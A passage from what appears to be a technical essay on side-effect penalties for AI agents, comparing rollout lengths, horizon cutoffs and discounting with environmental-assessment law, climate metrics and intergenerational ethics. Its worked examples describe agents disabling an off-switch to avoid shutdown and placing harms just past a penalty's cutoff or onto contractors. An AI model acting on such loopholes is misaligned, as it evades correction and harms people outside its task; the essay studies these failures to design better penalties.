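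| Steps after the action | Vase put on the belt | Agent did nothing | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | whole | whole | 0 |
| 1 | whole | whole | 0 |
| 2 | broken | whole | 1 |
| 3 and later | broken | whole | 1 |

Without a rollout, the agent sees only the first row and receives no penalty. With a rollout of two steps or more, it receives the penalty when it puts the vase down. At the next real step, it repeats the procedure from the new state. The vase is now on the belt in both copies and breaks in both, so the agent doesn't receive the penalty again.

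The off-switch example of Turner and colleagues shows how much a rollout can change the penalty. With an auxiliary goal that rewards every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch counts as a change of 1 in a single-step comparison and 250 in a comparison with actual shutdown. The single-step figure is the same for any γ:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 1$$

Even 1 is too high, because an agent that waits and then disables the switch is never switched off, so a direct count gives a difference of zero. The inaction rollout removes this second chance to disable the switch. In the baseline copy, the agent does nothing at step 2 either and shuts down, so its value is 0 and the penalty is the full 1/(1−γ).

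AUP divides the penalty by the value of doing nothing, here 249, and multiplies it by λ, which was 0.67. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore about 0.003 with the single-step comparison and 0.67 with the rollout. Reaching the goal afterwards adds 1−λ, or 0.33. Without a rollout, the agent gains about 0.33 by disabling the switch and going to the goal. With a rollout, it would lose 0.34 by doing so, so it lets itself be shut down. Both results match the experiments.

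The look-ahead has to run on both sides of the comparison. One of the planning agents simulated inaction after its own action but compared the result with the start of the run, when the agent was still on. It disabled the switch, just like the agent without a rollout.

Turner and colleagues ended these rollouts at step 9 of a 20-step run, but found the length hardly mattered as long as the rollouts covered the relevant events, which take two steps in the off-switch world. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty needs some rollout, but it can't show whether 9 steps is enough elsewhere. It also doesn't test the argument about unreliable forecasts, because the planning agents had perfect models.

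### One date, a window or every date

A designer who has two rollouts still has to decide at which steps to compare them. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a single date, perhaps 50 years after the AI is due to start, and ask whether an ideal observer looking at the world on that date could tell if anyone had switched the AI on. Because an observer who knew every fact might always be able to tell, they also consider giving the observer a growing random sample of the facts and asking how large it must be before one answer looks ten times as likely as the other. If the AI had reorganized the world, a small sample would be enough.

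They compare a low-impact AI to a 19th-century Londoner of whom no record remains. The comparison also shows a weakness of measuring impact at a single date, since a harm that has left no trace by then is not counted, however bad it was at the time. Krakovna and colleagues object that this measure, though simple to compute, misses every effect after that date.

Naiff and Goel discuss a fixed-length window. If the penalty adds up the deviations at every step in the window, it also counts damage that is repaired before the window ends. Krakovna and colleagues give every delay a weight. These weights shrink geometrically and add up to 1, so lasting damage that begins at delay k has a total weight of $\gamma^k$.

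| Effect (deviation of 1 while it lasts) | Step 9 only | Sum of steps 0 to 9 | Every step, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins at step 2 and lasts | 1 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Present at steps 3, 4 and 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Begins at step 50 and lasts | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

The columns have different scales, so each design needs its own λ. Only the weighted design catches the effect at step 50, and it gives very little weight to damage that heals. In this design, Krakovna and colleagues average each goal's value over the whole rollout before comparing the two worlds, so if an action makes a goal easier to reach at first and harder later, the early gain can cancel the later loss.

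### What happens at the edge

In the drum example, a window that ends at step 199 gives route B a penalty of 0, and a window that ends at step 200 gives it a penalty of 50. Route A has a penalty of 1 in both cases. The agent therefore buries the drum if the window ends before step 200. A single comparison at a step before 200 has the same result, provided the dead grass is still visible at that step.

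A designer who knows how long harms can take to appear can set m accordingly. The safety proof of Massiani and colleagues requires the same kind of knowledge. But the agent may be able to change the delay. Suppose the cutoff is 250 and the agent can give up 0.5 of its reward for a thicker drum that leaks at step 300 instead of 200, with the same probability and the same harm. The agent calculates a loss of 1 for route A, 50 for the ordinary drum and only 0.5 for the thicker drum, which leaks after the cutoff. It therefore buries the thicker drum, although the expected harm is still 50.

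A discount also rewards delay, but much less abruptly. At γ = 0.99, moving the leak from step 200 to step 300 lowers the penalty from 6.7 to 2.5. Using the thicker drum brings the total to 3.0, and the agent still takes route A. Under the cutoff, the same delay removes the whole penalty of 50, though the first 50 steps of delay don't reduce it at all. An agent that searches well for plans with low totals will tend to find the ones whose harm falls just outside the window.

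It also matters whether the window moves with the agent. Turner and colleagues' rollouts always end at step 9 of the run, so an agent looks eight steps ahead at step 1 but only one step ahead at step 8. If the window always ended at step 250, an agent could avoid the penalty without a thicker drum by burying the ordinary one at step 51, so that it leaked at step 251. A window that always reaches 250 steps ahead prevents this, but it doesn't stop the agent from choosing harms that take longer than that to appear.

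### Moving or softening the edge

Lengthening the window to fix this would require the distant predictions that the cutoff was supposed to exclude, and the agent would still ignore effects beyond the new cutoff. Computation is a smaller obstacle because it grows only in proportion to m. Rare events add to it, since the agent needs about 300 simulated runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a leak with a 1% probability at least once.

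Another fix is to keep the window short and add an estimate of everything after it, as AUP already does. In the off-switch world, the agent that disabled the switch is on from step 3 to step 9 while its counterpart is off, a difference of only seven steps. The penalty of 250 comes from the auxiliary values at the end of the rollout, which cover all later steps.

This works for shutdown because shutdown has already happened by step 9 and the agent can't reverse it. It works badly for the drum, which is still intact when a short rollout ends. The auxiliary values are calculated as if the agent pursues each goal as well as it can from then on, which includes digging up the drum in time if a leak would spoil the goal. The penalty then reflects the effort of digging and leaves out most of the harm from a leak that nobody prevents. The single-step comparison had the same flaw with the off-switch,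 because it was calculated as if the agent would disable the switch a step later.

The designer could instead estimate the harm if nobody intervenes. A crude estimate would be enough for the drum, because the agent takes route A as long as it puts the chance of a leak above 1%, and the true chance is 50%. But somebody has to supply the estimate, since an agent trained on 20-step runs has never seen a drum leak.

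Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, use an exact value of this kind to grade agents. In their model, the designer tells the agent its true goal only after it has been acting for a while. In their experiments, this happened at step 10 of a 20-step run. The agent's score was the reward it had earned by then under the true goal, plus the discounted value of the best it could still do from the state it had reached. They could calculate that value because their gridworlds were tiny. They judged the calculation far from feasible for SafeLife, a larger test environment.

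### A cutoff drawn at random

If a known edge invites the agent to place harms just beyond it, the designer could draw the cutoff at random. Call it T. An effect k steps away counts only if T is at least k, so the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T} d_k\Big] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} P(T \ge k)\, d_k$$

The weight on each step is the probability that the rollout gets that far. If the designer draws T uniformly from 1 to 400, a leak at step 200 has a weight of about 0.5, and the expected penalty for the drum is about 25. There is still a cutoff, though, since a leak at step 401 has no penalty. Removing the cutoff requires a T with no maximum. The simplest choice is to stop the rollout with a fixed probability p after each step, which gives T a geometric distribution. Then $P(T \ge k) = (1-p)^k$. A constant chance of ending gives the same weights, so the result is an ordinary discount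 with γ = 1−p. At p = 0.01, the expected penalty for the drum is again 6.7.

The repair removes the edge by turning the cutoff back into a discount. Computation is now limited only on average, and the required λ again grows exponentially with the delay. The agent must also choose without knowing T. Otherwise, it would bury the drum in the 87% of cases where the rollout stops before step 200.

The result of Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli extends this equivalence to their model of a designer who corrects the agent later. They give two reasons for assuming a geometric distribution of correction times. If the designer knows only the average time to correction, the geometric distribution adds the least further information. It is also the only discrete distribution without memory, meaning that the chance of correction at the next step never depends on how long the agent has already waited. One fixed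 policy can therefore be optimal throughout. They prove that, until the correction comes, the agent should act as if its reward for being in state s were

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s)\big]$$

with a discount factor of (1−p)γ. Here $\bar{R}(s)$ is the average reward over all the goals the designer might have in mind, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the best discounted total the agent could collect from s once it knew that the goal was R. With γ = 0.996 and an average wait of 100 steps, p is 0.01 and the new factor is about 0.986. That reduces the weight of step 200 from 0.45 to 0.06. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which contains the same analysis, it came as a surprise that the factor for side effects is always lower than the one the designer supplied.

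The same p also sets the penalty weight. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli rewrite the reward as $\bar{R}$ minus a penalty for the value the agent has lost compared with doing nothing from the start, weighted by p/(1−p). At p = 0.01 the weight is about 0.0101. A permanent loss of 1 per step lowers the value by 250 at γ = 0.996, so even this small weight gives a penalty of about 2.5 at every step until the correction.

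In their model, the world continues after the correction, and the second term of R′ measures what the agent can still achieve in it. The effects of lasting damage therefore still count after the random date, whereas a plain random cutoff would drop them. But a drum that is still intact at the correction raises the problem described above, because $V^*_R$ assumes that the agent will handle it perfectly from then on.

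### Actions that need a follow-up

Lindner and colleagues object to the rollout's assumption of inaction rather than to its length. An agent that jumps and then does nothing can't prepare its landing, so the rollout predicts a fall that the agent actually plans to avoid. The same problem affects any action that is safe only because of the action that follows it, and a longer rollout can make it worse.

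Suppose route A takes two actions, opening a hot tap and closing it one step later. An inaction rollout that starts after the first action leaves the tap running until the window ends. If the water kills one strip of grass per step, the predicted harm is 9 for a 9-step window and 200 for a 200-step window. Burying the drum has a penalty of 0 in the short window and 50 in the long one, so the agent buries it with either window, even though route A would kill only one strip.

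Lindner and colleagues propose rolling out a different policy after the action, such as the one the agent is currently following. The rollout would then include closing the tap, and a window of 200 steps would favour route A again. They leave the details to future work. The proposal has at least two difficulties. If the baseline copy still does nothing, the agent is penalised at every step for the effects of the rest of its plan. A ten-step plan that ends with one broken egg would incur the penalty for the egg ten times. If the baseline copy also follows the agent's policy, it breaks the egg one step later, and the penalty almost disappears.

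The proposal would also remove a use of the inaction rollout. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as the agent being off for that step, so the rollout also predicts what would happen if somebody shut the agent down right after the action. In that case, the tap really would keep running.

Naiff and Goel consider a version that avoids the repeated penalty. The agent chooses a plan for the whole window and compares it once with doing nothing for the same period. The plan can include the landing or the closing of the tap, and the agent has a reason to undo temporary changes, such as a door it opened on the way out. However, offsetting is possible again within the window, so the agent could put a rescued vase back on the belt. Harm that comes after the window still goes unpenalized, and with a window of 250 steps the agent would still buy the thicker drum.

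## How environmental assessment sets time limits

A designer who ends an agent's look-ahead at a fixed step still has to choose that step. Officials who approve mines, roads and dams have faced a similar choice for more than fifty years. Before deciding, they often require an environmental impact assessment, a study of the changes a project is likely to cause, the alternatives to it and ways to reduce the damage. The period the study covers is called its temporal boundary.

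The main environmental assessment rules in Canada, the European Union and the United States don't set the time limit as a number of years. The EU's 2011 directive on environmental impact assessment requires developers to describe effects in the short, medium and long term but doesn't define those terms. Canadian assessors base the limit on what the project affects. In American law, the limit depends on which effects are foreseeable and, since 2025, also on who would cause them.

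### A boundary for each thing affected

Canadian assessors begin by listing "valued components", which are things that people care about and that a project could affect, such as a fish population or a community's health. In *Generic requirements for Impact Statements* (2025), the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada asks developers to set one time boundary that covers all phases of the project and longer ones for effects that accumulate with those of other projects. Developers must justify the boundary for each component separately.

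The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *Assessing Cumulative Environmental Effects under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, 2012* (2018) advises against setting an assessment's time limits by project phases alone (construction, operation, decommissioning and abandonment), because part of the environment can take longer to react or recover than the project lasts. For example, damage to an animal population may take several generations to show.

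The agency's main alternative is to follow the component until it recovers. Recovery can mean a return to the earlier state or to some other acceptable target, so somebody has to choose one. If a pipeline corridor crosses farmland that was once prairie, the boundary is the date when farming can resume. Waiting for the native prairie to return would extend the assessment indefinitely.

Cumulative effects can extend an assessment's time limits into both the past and the future. In one of the agency's examples, a new hydroelectric reservoir floods land, and mercury from the submerged plants and soil enters the water and builds up in fish that an Indigenous group eats. A pulp mill that ran for 50 years and closed 25 years ago has already contaminated the same fish. The assessment therefore covers the past 75 years, starting when the mill opened, and the next 30 years if the mercury from both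 sources should have fallen to a safe level by then. Although the mill and the reservoir never operate at the same time, an assessor who considered only the reservoir would underestimate the danger to the people eating the fish.

The Impact Assessment Agency's *Policy Framework for Assessing Cumulative Effects under the Impact Assessment Act* (2023) requires assessors to include other developers' future projects if they are certain, and generally also if they are reasonably foreseeable. A project is foreseeable if, for example, its developer has publicly announced that it will apply for the permits. Anyone can check for an announcement, which is much easier than agreeing on how likely the project is.

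The Canadian documents don't treat uncertainty as a reason to leave out an effect. The 2023 framework asks assessors to consider possible cumulative effects even when they have little data, and to describe the uncertainty. The 2018 guidance does warn that a boundary can be too wide for assessors to get the information they need, and it accepts a shorter look back when records are missing. For example, assessors may have to rely on 25 years of monitoring for a bird that lost most of its habitat over 50 years.

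These methods give different results for the buried drum. Suppose cleaning the machine takes 20 steps. A boundary based on the project's phases ends at step 20, so route B has a penalty of 0 and the agent buries the drum. An assessor who follows the component would list the groundwater, date the possible leak at step 200 and extend the boundary until the water was clean again. Route B would then have a penalty of 50, and the agent would take route A.

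However, the assessor gets this right only because they know that drums leak. If a designer turned the recovery rule into code, the agent might stop counting side effects as soon as the world matched the baseline again. An intact drum leaves the groundwater clean, so the agent would stop counting just after the burial. Recovery is a good guide to damage that has already begun but not to damage that may come later, which is why regulators of nuclear waste set dose limits for periods far longer than a site's operation.

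### Foreseeable effects in American law

The main American law is the U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), or NEPA. Before a federal agency takes or approves a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish a statement of the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects". The statement must also cover the relation between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources.

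The time limits in NEPA apply to preparing documents. An agency has two years to finish a full environmental impact statement, which may run to 150 pages, or 300 if the case is extraordinarily complex. When the agency decides how thorough a review to make, it need not commission new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and delay are reasonable. Which effects count as foreseeable therefore depends partly on how much research the agency must do.

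For decades, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, set the detailed rules for environmental assessment. Its 1978 regulations covered cumulative effects, whoever caused them, and indirect effects, which occur later or farther away but are still reasonably foreseeable. The regulations therefore did not exclude an effect just because it would occur late.

The Supreme Court narrowed this test on May 29, 2025, in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal board that licenses railways had published a statement of more than 3,600 pages on the line. A federal appeals court found the statement inadequate because the board had not analyzed the additional drilling in the basin or the refining on the Gulf Coast. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse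 that ruling. As Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, an agency need not analyze the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, or that third parties would start outside the agency's authority. Courts must also defer to an agency's reasonable judgment about where to draw the line.

The phrase "separate in time" applies to other projects. It sets no horizon cutoff for a project's own effects, which can still count however late or far away they appear. The Court's examples include run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven County Decision* (2025) contrasts this with a housing development that someone might later build near a new highway. Unlike the run-off, the housing requires further action by a developer and usually a permit from a different agency.

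The Court accepted that an effect may be foreseeable in fact and still fall outside the review. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, objects that this replaces a question about causes with one about jurisdiction. An agency can now leave out a project's largest consequence because another body regulates it, even if no other body reviews it. Paterson's main example is the Keystone XL pipeline. Much of the ten-year dispute over its environmental statements concerned oil extraction in Canada and the burning of the fuel, and most of that analysis would have been optional after Seven County. Lower courts have already applied the ruling to gas pipelines. In September 2025 the appeals court in Washington held that Seven County had overturned a 2017 precedent requiring regulators to estimate emissions from burning the gas.

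The Court's reasons resemble the case for a short rollout. A railway's consequences never end, so if judges could always demand that one more be considered, no impact statement would ever be complete. But the Court's rule doesn't exclude consequences according to how hard they are to predict. Legal Planet's contributors point out that the combined choices of millions of car buyers are often easier to forecast than the decision of one refinery, though both are third parties. It is unclear how courts will treat effects that depend on car buyers.

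The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that detailed what "reasonably foreseeable" meant in an interim rule of February 2025. It confirmed the withdrawal in its final rule of January 8, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Agencies now rely on the statute, the Court's reading of it and their own procedures. According to Kranz and Perls, the council tells agencies in its new guidance to avoid the concept of cumulative effects.

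Congress is also changing the statute. At the start of December 2026 it sent the president the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) describes as a landmark permitting reform. Before the bill passed, Bookbinder, a critic of it, wrote in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) that it would exempt more projects from NEPA and make what remained of the law unenforceable in court.

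A separate bill, the SPEED Act, directly addresses the scope of a review. The version that the U.S. House passed would limit reviews to effects that the immediate project proximately causes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. An earlier text, in a House committee report, would have forbidden agencies to consider effects that are "separate in time or place from the project or action". Seven County lets an agency look further than it must, and this wording would have prevented that. Read literally, it would also exclude a project's own late effects, such as a leak from a buried drum.

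### The opposite answer in Britain

A year before Seven County, the UK Supreme Court decided a similar question the other way. In R (Finch) v Surrey County Council (June 2024), the council had approved new oil wells at Horse Hill after an assessment that counted only the greenhouse gases released at the site. The court held, by three votes to two, that the assessment should have included the gases from burning the oil. Everybody agreed that the oil would be refined and burned. The majority concluded that these emissions were effects of the extraction, even though they would occur later and elsewhere, after other companies had refined the oil.

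The British test also has a limit, because it excludes effects that can only be guessed at. The majority contrasted oil with steel, which manufacturers can turn into so many products that nobody could meaningfully estimate the emissions from their use when a steelworks applies for permission. The American court, by contrast, excluded some effects that are easy to forecast. The legal settings also differ, since the British regulations implement the EU directive, which expressly covers indirect effects, while the American ruling rests heavily on deference to agencies.

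A designer could use either test to decide which effects a penalty covers. If the drum rusts through, both tests include the leak, because it follows from the burial without any further decision. Suppose instead that the drum leaks only if a builder later digs up the site, which has a 50% chance of happening. The expected harm is still 50. An agent following the American rule could treat the digging as a separate project and ignore the leak. An agent following the British rule would have to check whether evidence supports the 50% forecast.

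The American rule would also reward the agent for having other people cause a harm, much as a horizon cutoff rewards it for delaying one. The agent could hand the drum to a contractor, and the decision to bury it would then count as the contractor's project.

### Methane over 20 and 100 years

Climate policy contains a horizon cutoff that decides real choices. To compare greenhouse gases, governments use the global warming potential (GWP), which is the warming effect of a kilogram of a gas, added up over H years, divided by the same sum for a kilogram of carbon dioxide:

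$$\text{GWP}_H = \frac{\int_0^H F_{\text{gas}}(t)\,dt}{\int_0^H F_{\text{CO}_2}(t)\,dt}$$

F(t) is the radiative forcing t years after the release, meaning the extra energy per second that the gas keeps in the climate system.

The Sixth Assessment Report (2021) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives methane from fossil sources a global warming potential (GWP) of 82.5 over 20 years, 29.8 over 100 years and 10.0 over 500 years. Methane lasts about 12 years in the air on average, so it does over 80% of its warming in the first 20 years. Carbon dioxide lasts much longer, and its total warming by year 100 is more than three times its total by year 20. A longer window therefore adds little to methane's total and a lot to carbon dioxide's, which lowers the GWP, the ratio of the two.

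Suppose a company can prevent the leak of one tonne of methane by running equipment that emits 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The company should run the equipment if the methane is assessed over 20 years, because it then counts as 82.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but not over 100 years, where it counts as only 29.8. The answer depends on the horizon whenever the equipment emits between 29.8 and 82.5 tonnes. Better climate science would not change this, since the IPCC's uncertainty ranges (about 57 to 108 tonnes over 20 years and 19 to 41 over 100) don't overlap.

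Most governments use a 100-year horizon, largely by convention. Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, worked out which discount rate would justify it. They estimated the economic damage over time from releasing methane and from releasing carbon dioxide, discounted both, and took the ratio. This ratio equals the 100-year GWP at a discount rate of 3.3% a year, with the middle half of their sensitivity tests between 2.7% and 4.1%. Economists often use rates in this range for climate damage. Higher rates correspond to shorter horizons.

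A time cutoff can have the same result as a substantial discount, even though it looks neutral because it has no discount factor. At a discount rate of 3.3%, γ is about 0.968 per year, the effective horizon is about 31 years, and an effect in year 100 keeps 3.9% of its weight. A rate of this size usually combines pure time preference with the expectation that later generations will be richer. That expectation has no obvious counterpart in a gridworld.

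The match holds only for this pair of gases. Let each step in the drum example be a year, and compare the two weightings for drums that leak at different dates:

| Year of the leak | Penalty for route B, 100-year cutoff | Penalty for route B, 3.3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 9.9 |
| 90 | 50 | 2.7 |
| 110 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.08 |

Route A still has a penalty of 1. The cutoff and the discount lead the agent to choose different routes only if the leak comes between about year 100 and year 120, but the penalties they produce are far apart. If using a safer container reduced reward by 5 units, an agent that expected a leak in year 90 would use it under the cutoff but not under the discount. A designer therefore can't convert a cutoff into a single discount and use it for every kind of side effect.

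### Landfills over a century and over millennia

Life-cycle assessment adds up the environmental effects of a product from raw material to disposal. Landfills are hard to assess this way because they release substances very slowly. Ecoinvent, a widely used database for such studies, lists a landfill's emissions in the first 100 years separately from later emissions, which it models over 60,000 years.

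The choice between these periods can reverse a ranking. For example, a tonne of polyethylene, the plastic in carrier bags, can be burned for energy or buried. Polyethylene is about 86% carbon, so burning it releases roughly 3.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the energy replaces fuels that would have released 2 tonnes, the net release is 1.1 tonnes. Suppose also that 1% of buried plastic decays per century, releasing all its carbon as carbon dioxide.

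| Period counted | Burn the plastic | Bury the plastic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.1 tonnes | 0.03 tonnes |
| Until the plastic has decayed | 1.1 tonnes | 3.1 tonnes |

Burial looks more than thirty times better than burning over a century, but is almost three times worse over the full period. If decay is steady, the ranking changes after about 3,600 years. The result also depends on which fuel the energy from burning replaces. If that energy replaced clean electricity, burning would save nothing and burial would never be worse.

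A very long period creates the opposite problem. If a landfill leaked a toxic metal at a constant rate for 60,000 years, less than 0.2% of the total would leak in the first century. Nearly all of the result would then depend on a model's predictions for a site that engineers have observed for a few decades at most. Reporting the two totals separately lets readers see how much of the result comes from each period. A side-effect penalty has to combine them into one number, so its designer must decide how much weight to give the later total before the agent acts.

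### From a report to a penalty

In Seven County, the Supreme Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*). NEPA requires an agency to describe effects but doesn't specify how to weigh them. A badly chosen time limit therefore does limited damage. Officials may look beyond the legal minimum, residents can point out what the study missed, and other laws may forbid the harm anyway. By contrast, if a side-effect penalty leaves out an effect, the agent gives that effect zero weight, and nobody reads the calculation before the agent acts.

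People can also check an assessment's predictions later. Canada's Impact Assessment Agency requires a follow-up program for harmful effects within federal responsibility, in which the developer compares the predictions with measurements and decides whether further protection is necessary. Researchers have used such records to audit the forecasts of past assessments. Monitoring would detect the drum's leak at step 200 even if the original study had stopped at step 100, though by then the harm would have begun. An agent that shuts down after finishing its task does no such monitoring.

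Developers also exploit the rules. Some split one project into several small ones so that each seems harmless, which American lawyers call segmentation and courts have long treated as unlawful. Kranz and Perls worry that Seven County blurs the line between segmentation and projects that really are separate. But a developer usually compares only a handful of designs and must explain to a reviewer why a drum needs walls that last exactly until the assessment ends, while an agent may compare thousands of plans without explaining any of them. A boundary that works well enough for developers could therefore fail quickly when an agent optimizes against it.

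Some parts of the practice could still transfer to side-effect penalties. When conditions would change anyway, Canadian assessors compare the future with the project to the future without it, as the inaction baseline does. They also set a separate time limit for each environmental component, whereas most side-effect penalties use one rollout length for everything. A designer could instead track effects on groundwater for centuries and scuffs on a floor for minutes.

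This would help with the thicker drum, which leaks too late for a fixed cutoff to catch. If the window for groundwater lasts until the water has recovered from any leak, it includes the late leak, and the thicker drum counts 50.5 against the agent instead of 0.5. The agent then takes route A, provided the designer thought to list groundwater.

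## The case for giving distant side effects full weight

A discount, a horizon cutoff and a legal time limit can each lead an agent to bury the drum because the leak comes late. The alternative is to count a harm at step 200 as much as the same harm at step 1. Delay then matters only if it changes something else, such as the chance that the harm happens or the number of people it reaches. The arguments for this rule come from moral philosophy and welfare economics, where people have debated it for about a century.

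### Why a date is not a reason

In a 1928 paper on how much a society should save, the economist Frank Ramsey gave every generation equal weight and called time discounting "ethically indefensible", a product of weak imagination (HET Website, *The Ramsey Exercise*). He had spoken differently about discounting in an earlier after-dinner talk to a private society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favors Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate and the 1928 paper expressed a public one. The public rate is the relevant one for a side-effect penalty, which mostly protects people other than the agent's user.

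In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit asks how much weight we should give to remote effects of pollution, such as accidental deaths from escaped radiation. This case is much like that of the drum.

The basic argument is impartiality. In *Discounting for climate change*, a survey published in 2017 as *Discounting for Public Policy*, Greaves uses the example of curing a headache. If the person, the pain and the circumstances are the same, it is hard to see why the value of the cure should depend on the year. Greaves lists Ramsey and the philosopher John Broome among many who treat this as close to an axiom.

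Pure time preference also conflicts with the Pareto principle, which ranks an outcome higher if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, would be slightly happier in the next, and the choice made no difference to anyone else. The later life is better under this principle, but a positive discount rate can rank the earlier one higher. Past events raise another problem. If a rate of 3% a year applied to the past, a death in 1926 would count about 19 times as much as a death in 2026. If the rate applied only to the future, people could foresee that they would later regret a choice even though they had learned nothing new in the meantime.

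Discounting affects people alive today as well as those not yet born because, as Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out, generations overlap. At a discount rate of 3% a year, with 25 years between generations, a policy gives the lifetime welfare of people over 50 twice as much weight as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, though all three generations may be alive. A drum that leaks in 60 years would mostly harm people who are now children or not yet born.

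### What else a discount rate contains

Many economists who reject pure time preference still discount, because the rates they use have other components. The standard formula, named after Ramsey, is

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, meaning goods and services rather than well-being. The rate of pure time preference is δ, the growth rate of consumption is g, and η measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate policy for the British government used 0.1% for δ, 1 for η and 1.3% for g, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus used 1%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5%. Preventing a loss of 100 units a century from now is worth about 25 units today at Stern's rate and 0.7 at Nordhaus's. Differences in growth and η account for most of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates,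 and δ, the focus of their famous dispute about the ethics of time, accounts for only 0.9. Stern's 0.1% is itself an estimate of the yearly probability that humanity goes extinct for reasons unrelated to climate, not a preference for earlier well-being over later.

A designer can account for each of these considerations directly. With Stern's figures, people a century from now consume about 3.7 times as much as people today, so losing a unit of consumption hurts them about a quarter as much. If they turn out poorer than people today, the same loss hurts them more than it would hurt us. This adjustment doesn't suit some harms, since solvent in drinking water is just as poisonous to rich people. A penalty that measures the harm itself doesn't need a general growth discount.

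Lost opportunities work similarly. Money spent on preventing a leak could have been invested, and at a return of 3% a year, one unit becomes 19 after a century. If somebody would actually set that money aside and it would fully repair the damage, waiting could be the better plan. Greaves notes that this compares two projects, which is a different question from whether the project is better than spending the money now. The agent with the drum has no fund to pay into. If it had one, burying the drum and paying into the fund would be a third option with its own cost.

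### The defence of a positive rate

Some philosophers and economists still defend a positive δ. Most people think it permissible to care more about their own children than about strangers, and the economist Kenneth Arrow extended this to generations. Mogensen defends pure time preference on this ground in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, and suggests that moral philosophers have converged on zero partly because they neglected this argument. Greaves reports that several authors, including Cowen and Parfit in *Against the social discount rate* (1992), reply that one can consider later well-being just as valuable without requiring everybody to maximise total value. People would then still be allowed to favor those close to them to a limited extent, and the measure of value would stay impartial.

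Partiality of this kind depends on relationships between generations, so it gives no reason to discount a leak 200 steps away when a step lasts a second and the same people are in the building. It could give a reason to discount a drum's leak 200 years away, but the designer would then be deciding how far an artificial agent may favor living people over their descendants. A γ inherited from the learning algorithm seems a poor basis for that decision.

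Arrow also argued that a zero rate would require too much sacrifice. He calculated that, under assumptions that look plausible, people would have to save more than two thirds of their income for later generations, who would probably be richer anyway. Some economists respond by raising η, which reduces the value of further gains to the rich, and others by assuming faster technical progress.

Side-effect penalties have a version of this problem. Suppose a task is worth 50 and leaves a scratch that counts as a deviation of 0.01 at each of the next 10,000 steps. The undiscounted total is 100, so at λ = 1 the agent refuses the task. At γ = 0.99 the total is about 1, so the agent accepts it. The designer can get the same result without discounting by lowering λ to 0.1. The penalties are then 10 for the scratch, 5 for the drum and 0.1 for the dead grass. The agent still prefers route A to route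 B, because a lower λ, unlike a discount, doesn't change the ranking of early and late harms.

The last argument for discounting appeals to democracy. People discount their own futures, and the economist Stephen Marglin held that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens. His opponents, following Arthur Pigou, see the state as a trustee for the unborn too. Greaves, drawing partly on Cowen and Parfit, explains that people's impatience about their own future is poor evidence about how to treat somebody else's. A user might reasonably tell an agent to discount future damage to the user's own garden, but that preference would not justify discounting damage to the neighbors' groundwater.

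### Counting uncertainty once

If the date has no weight of its own, the penalty for a plan is the sum of its expected harms. Write $p_t$ for the probability that a harm happens at step t and $H_t$ for its size:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_t p_t H_t$$

Route B then keeps its full penalty of 50, against 1 for route A, so the agent takes route A however late the leak comes. The agent gains nothing by paying for the thicker drum to delay the harm, and λ does not have to grow with the delay.

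$p_t$ already includes the uncertainty about the distant future that people often use to justify a discount here. Multiplying by $\gamma^{200}$ as well is legitimate only if $\gamma$ stands for something that $p_t$ leaves out. For the drum, that depends on whether the 0.5 already allows for somebody removing it.

A drum can leak at step 200 only if nobody has removed it by then, so if the overall chance of that leak is 0.5, the chance that the drum is still there must be at least 0.5. The removal rate can therefore be no more than about 0.35% per step. A designer who believes both in the overall chance of 0.5 and in the 1% removal rate behind γ = 0.99 must be wrong about at least one of them.

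Doubt about the probability doesn't justify a discount either. If the chance of a leak could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, with every value equally likely, its average is still 0.5 and the expected harm is still 50. Doubt lowers the penalty only if the designer has reason to think the forecast is too high. The drawback of having no discount is that nothing protects the agent from bad forecasts. If the model gives the leak a probability of 0.5 when the true figure is 0.001, the agent is penalized 50 for an expected harm of 0.1, and the same error adds as much to the penalty for a distant leak as for a near one.

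### What undiscounted reachability leaves out

Giving all dates full weight is not the same as setting every discount in the design to 1. The discount inside relative reachability, $\gamma_r$, shows the difference. Krakovna and colleagues prove that as $\gamma_r$ approaches 1, the reachability of state y from state x approaches

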